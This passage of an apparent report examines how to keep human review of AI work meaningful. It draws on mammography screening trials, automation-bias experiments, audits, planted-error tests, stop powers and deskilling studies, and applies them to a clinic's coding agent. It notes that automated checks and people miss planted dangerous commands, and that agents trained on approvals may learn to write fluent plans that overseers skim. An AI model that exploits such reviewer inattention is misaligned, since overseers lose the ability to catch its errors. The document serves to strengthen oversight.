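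The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) reports a ratio of 0.88 between the groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the arrangement passed. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance.

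The rise in detection was larger. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an early analysis of the first 80,033 women, which had left some doubt about the rise, with 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. In the full trial, radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared later. Many of the extra cancers would therefore have appeared after the two years, or perhaps never have caused trouble. Most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. RACGP reports that the AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, though the trial was too small to test this properly.

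AJMC also notes that the trial covered only one country and one round of screening, and that less experienced radiologists might have done worse. Because the trial compared two whole arrangements, it can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of pointing out suspicious findings.

The single readings still mattered. In a retrospective study of the same version of the software, 12.9% of the cancers found at screening had scored below 10. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the images showing each of those cancers. A radiologist who assumed that a low score meant a healthy woman would have missed some of the cancers.

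MASAI is good evidence that software can remove much of the repetition from a review job while people still make the judgements. The radiologists' judgement was skilled but not open-ended, because everyone agrees that the aim is to find cancer and doctors can later check whether it was found. The radiologists also saw the images, whereas an officer who reads an AI's summary of forty witness statements may never see the statements.

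### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer may find it hard to form a different one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the supposed AI rating was correct, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

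One remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar methods in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. The other two methods made people wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Participants using these methods followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got the suggestion immediately with an explanation, though they still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, which gives software companies a reason not to offer those designs.

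Screening programmes can keep the radiologists' and the AI's judgements separate for years. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading, but it saves less of the radiologists' time than the MASAI arrangement because two people still read every mammogram.

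The measure is time-consuming when the AI's product takes long to make, as with a summary of forty witness statements. A shorter version is possible for plans. Before opening the agent's plan for sending reminders, the clinic's developer could write three lines on what it should contain and what could go wrong. If the developer expected a check for patients who share a telephone and the plan has none, the gap is obvious.

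### Reasons for saying yes

Many forms require reviewers to explain a refusal but let them approve with a click, which makes approval the easier choice for a tired reviewer. Requiring a reason for both decisions removes that advantage. An auditor can also test a reason such as "I checked the times against the opening hours."

The closest evidence concerns accountability in general. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment in which students did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. The experiment did not test written reasons for each approval, and results from students in a single session may not apply well to reviewers who have done the job for years.

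Requiring reviewers to write a reason for each decision is workable only when there are few decisions. If each reason takes a minute, the rule adds four minutes to a day with four plans, but more than six and a half hours to a day with 400 commands. Reviewers who had to explain every command would soon paste the same sentence each time.

### Audits and planted errors

An organisation can find bad work that reviewers let through by having a second person judge a random sample of approvals without seeing the original verdict.

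Suppose the clinic samples 30 approvals a month. If one approval in ten is a mistake, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one mistake. If the rate is one in a hundred, the chance is only 26%. An audit this small can expose habitual rubber-stamping but will usually miss an occasional lapse, so the clinic should add the riskiest decisions to its random sample.

Audits can change behaviour when they examine the work itself. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. He had engineers dig into the finished roads to estimate how much material was there. When the government raised the chance of an audit from about 4% to certainty, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. Inattention may respond differently to audits than theft does, because people often don't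 know that their attention has slipped.

Mitchell and colleagues give another reason to audit approvals. If a company trains its agents on what users approve, and tired users approve anything fluent, the agents may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Audits could keep those careless approvals out of the training data.

An organisation can plant errors to test a reviewer without waiting for a real mistake. It adds a known fault to some of the agent's output, makes sure the fault can't take effect, and records whether the reviewer catches it. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then telling screeners about any they missed.

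Planted errors may also keep people alert, because they make faults less rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced the misses. Reading an agent's plan is a different task, so this is only indirect evidence for using planted errors with agents.

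Someone has to invent realistic faults, and reviewers may learn to recognise them or resent being tricked. One planted fault a fortnight also gives only 26 results a year, too few to distinguish a reviewer who catches 70% from one who catches 80%. The clinic would learn more by pooling its reviewers' results. It should also include sound plans, as Lavinda did with her correct case. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed fault with a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes.

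### Caseload and the power to stop

Limiting caseload protects the time that every other measure requires. If a careful review of a plan takes 13 minutes and the developer has an hour, they can review four plans. The fifth has to wait or go to someone else. The evidence for limits comes mainly from jobs without them, such as reviewing code at the software company where workloads doubled. That company did not test smaller workloads in a randomized experiment.

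Limiting the number of items each reviewer handles leaves agents idle or requires the employer to pay for more reviewers. It also gives agents' users a reason to submit fewer but larger plans, so the employer has to limit hours of review as well. Even then, reviewers may spend the time they gain on other work.

Giving reviewers time helps little if they can't stop anything. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a person has no meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the change has happened. It calls for a checkpoint before the risky action, an independent basis for judging that action, and a decision that can halt the agent.

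Reviewers must also be able to use this power without being penalized. At Toyota, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, a team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem in time. Pulling the cord is an ordinary part of the job. But a reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of releases may lose money by blocking one, however easy the software makes it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend removing output targets and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval.

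There will be false stops, and each one will delay something useful. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that overseers need meaningful alternatives. At the clinic, one alternative could be a list of tomorrow's patients for receptionists to telephone. Without it, the manager has to choose between a doubtful release and no reminders at all, and will probably choose the release. No experiment has compared AI reviewers who can stop a system freely with reviewers who face consequences for doing so, so the case for this measure rests on common sense and experience in other industries.

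### Revising the standard

To keep a review role open-ended, an employer also has to give reviewers some power to change what they are checking for.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* separates people who correct single outputs as they appear from people who study many outputs and redesign the system. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual reports while a designer looks for drift over several months. The division makes sense, but the radiologist may be the first to notice that the system is designed to detect the wrong thing. If nobody tells the designer, the radiologist keeps correcting the same fault and the standard never improves.

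Baum and colleagues make this passing-on part of oversight. When the research leader reviews a week of refusals, she may discover a commitment to her students that she never wrote down, or cases where she doesn't know what she would have wanted. She then revises the agent's instructions, runs it again and reviews the results. This process makes deliberate use of the criteria drift seen in grading experiments. Students should also be able to object, because they may see a harm she has overlooked.

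Revising a review standard takes regular attention, and an employer or funder may limit what reviewers can change. The clinic's reviewers could test each new standard on old cases at a monthly meeting before adopting it. Nobody has shown that reviewers who can revise their standard catch more errors, but letting them do so might still be worthwhile if it leads them to look for the right errors.

### Keeping the skill to judge

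The more experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were better at resisting wrong advice. Oversight therefore depends on skill, which working with AI may reduce.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Randomised trials have found that AI can help doctors detect them. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how often the same doctors found adenomas without AI, before and after it was introduced. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it in some examinations but not others. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after.

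The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but AI may not have caused all of it. The study was observational, so the patients before and after could have differed. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those done with AI, and tired doctors may miss more. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so three months is unlikely to have erased their skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to point something out. That would still be a problem whenever the software was off, but practice might quickly reverse it.

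Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Doctors who did this with patients could miss adenomas that the software would have found, so they might practise on recordings instead. The clinic's developer could write one small change by hand each week, which would mean a few hours of slower work.

People who never had the skill need a way to learn it. Rousse and Scapini worry that AI is removing the junior jobs in which people used to learn. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI has caused, but an employer that stops hiring juniors for any reason will eventually run out of experienced reviewers.

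Rousse and Scapini propose *AI-calibrated apprenticeship*, in which beginners learn a trade partly by examining what AI gets wrong. A trainee accountant would do only enough reconciliations by hand to understand the work. They would also compare the AI's results with known examples and hear from an experienced accountant why one result is sound and another isn't. Employers would protect some junior roles with small but real responsibilities, keep a shared library of AI failures, and have trainees compare their judgements with one another's.

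This could expose a beginner to more odd cases in a month than a traditional apprentice saw in a year. But the employer pays for the training, and a competitor may hire the trainee as soon as they are useful. Some errors may also be obvious only to someone who has made them, and nobody has compared these apprentices with people who learned by doing the work themselves.

### The six roles redesigned

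The clinic could combine several of these measures. Suppose, for illustration, that its developer now answers 400 permission prompts a day at 8 seconds each, which takes just over 53 minutes. Reviewing four plans at 13 minutes each would take about the same time, 52 minutes.

| Role | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the aim | The developer types one sentence | The developer and a receptionist write down the aim, its limits and the cases the agent must hand back |
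| Approving the plan | The developer skims it | The developer notes what to expect, then spends 13 minutes on each of four plans |
| Approving each command | The developer answers 400 prompts | Software checks them, and a person decides only on commands that nobody can undo |
| Reviewing the finished change | The developer reads the agent's summary | A colleague compares the change with the plan |
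| Handling exceptions | The developer decides alone | Receptionists decide, record why and propose changes to the handbook |
| Deciding on release | The manager clicks "approve" | The manager writes down whom the release might harm, and can delay it without missing a target |

Dropping the prompts frees enough time for the plans but not for everything else. If two commands a day need five minutes each and a colleague audits ten others at two minutes each, the clinic has to find another half hour a day. It also needs more of the receptionists' time.

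When people stop reviewing individual steps, they can miss errors that aren't visible in the plan. A plan to merge duplicate patient records sounds sensible, but the command might treat any two patients with the same telephone number as duplicates and merge a mother's record with her daughter's. The automated check might allow the command because it deletes nothing, and the audit might not find the error for weeks.

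The loss from dropping human review may be small on average. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the automated check missed 11% and people missed about 86%. If their misses were unrelated, then out of every 100 dangerous commands, 11 would get past the check and people would stop one or two of those. But one of those might be the command that wipes the appointment book, so people should still decide on actions that can't be undone. The developer also loses a feel for how the agent works, though reading the full record of one task a week might preserve some of it.

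### When the measures become boxes to tick

All of this could end as paperwork. Reviewers might paste in their reasons and skip the monthly meeting, leaving the clinic with a thick file to show an inspector. Surgical teams have completed checklists without doing the checks. Baum and colleagues accept that people could follow their own proposal just for show, and claim only that a well-kept record makes this easier to spot.

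The measures differ, however, in how easily a careless reviewer can fake them, as well as in how well anyone has tested them.

| Measure | Evidence so far | What a careless reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans instead of steps | Proposed, with no test using planted bad plans | Approve plans unread |
| Software sorts the cases | Large randomised trial in mammography | Trust every low score |
| Own judgement first | Short experiments, and use in screening | Enter something vague |
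| Reasons for agreement | Laboratory work on accountability in general | Paste an old reason |
| Sampled audits | Field experiment on corruption | Hope to escape the sample |
| Planted errors | Laboratory work on visual search | Learn to recognise the plants |
| Caseload limits | Observation of overloaded reviewers | Use the time for other work |
| Power to stop | Proposed for AI, familiar in factories | Never use it |
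| Power to revise the standard | Proposed | Leave the standard alone |

Blind audits and planted errors are the hardest measures to fake, because their results depend on what the reviewer notices. The clinic can use them to test the other measures. For example, it could require written reasons from a randomly chosen half of its reviewers for three months, and plant the same faults in the work that all of them review. If those who write reasons catch no more faults than the others and reject just as much good work, the clinic should stop requiring them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly recommends measuring what overseers detect, how well they intervene, how long they take and whether the system recovers.

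Managers could still corrupt these tests by planting only easy faults, so someone who gains nothing from a good score should choose the faults. If reviewers with enough time, skill and authority still miss most of them, the clinic should narrow what the agent may do or switch it off.
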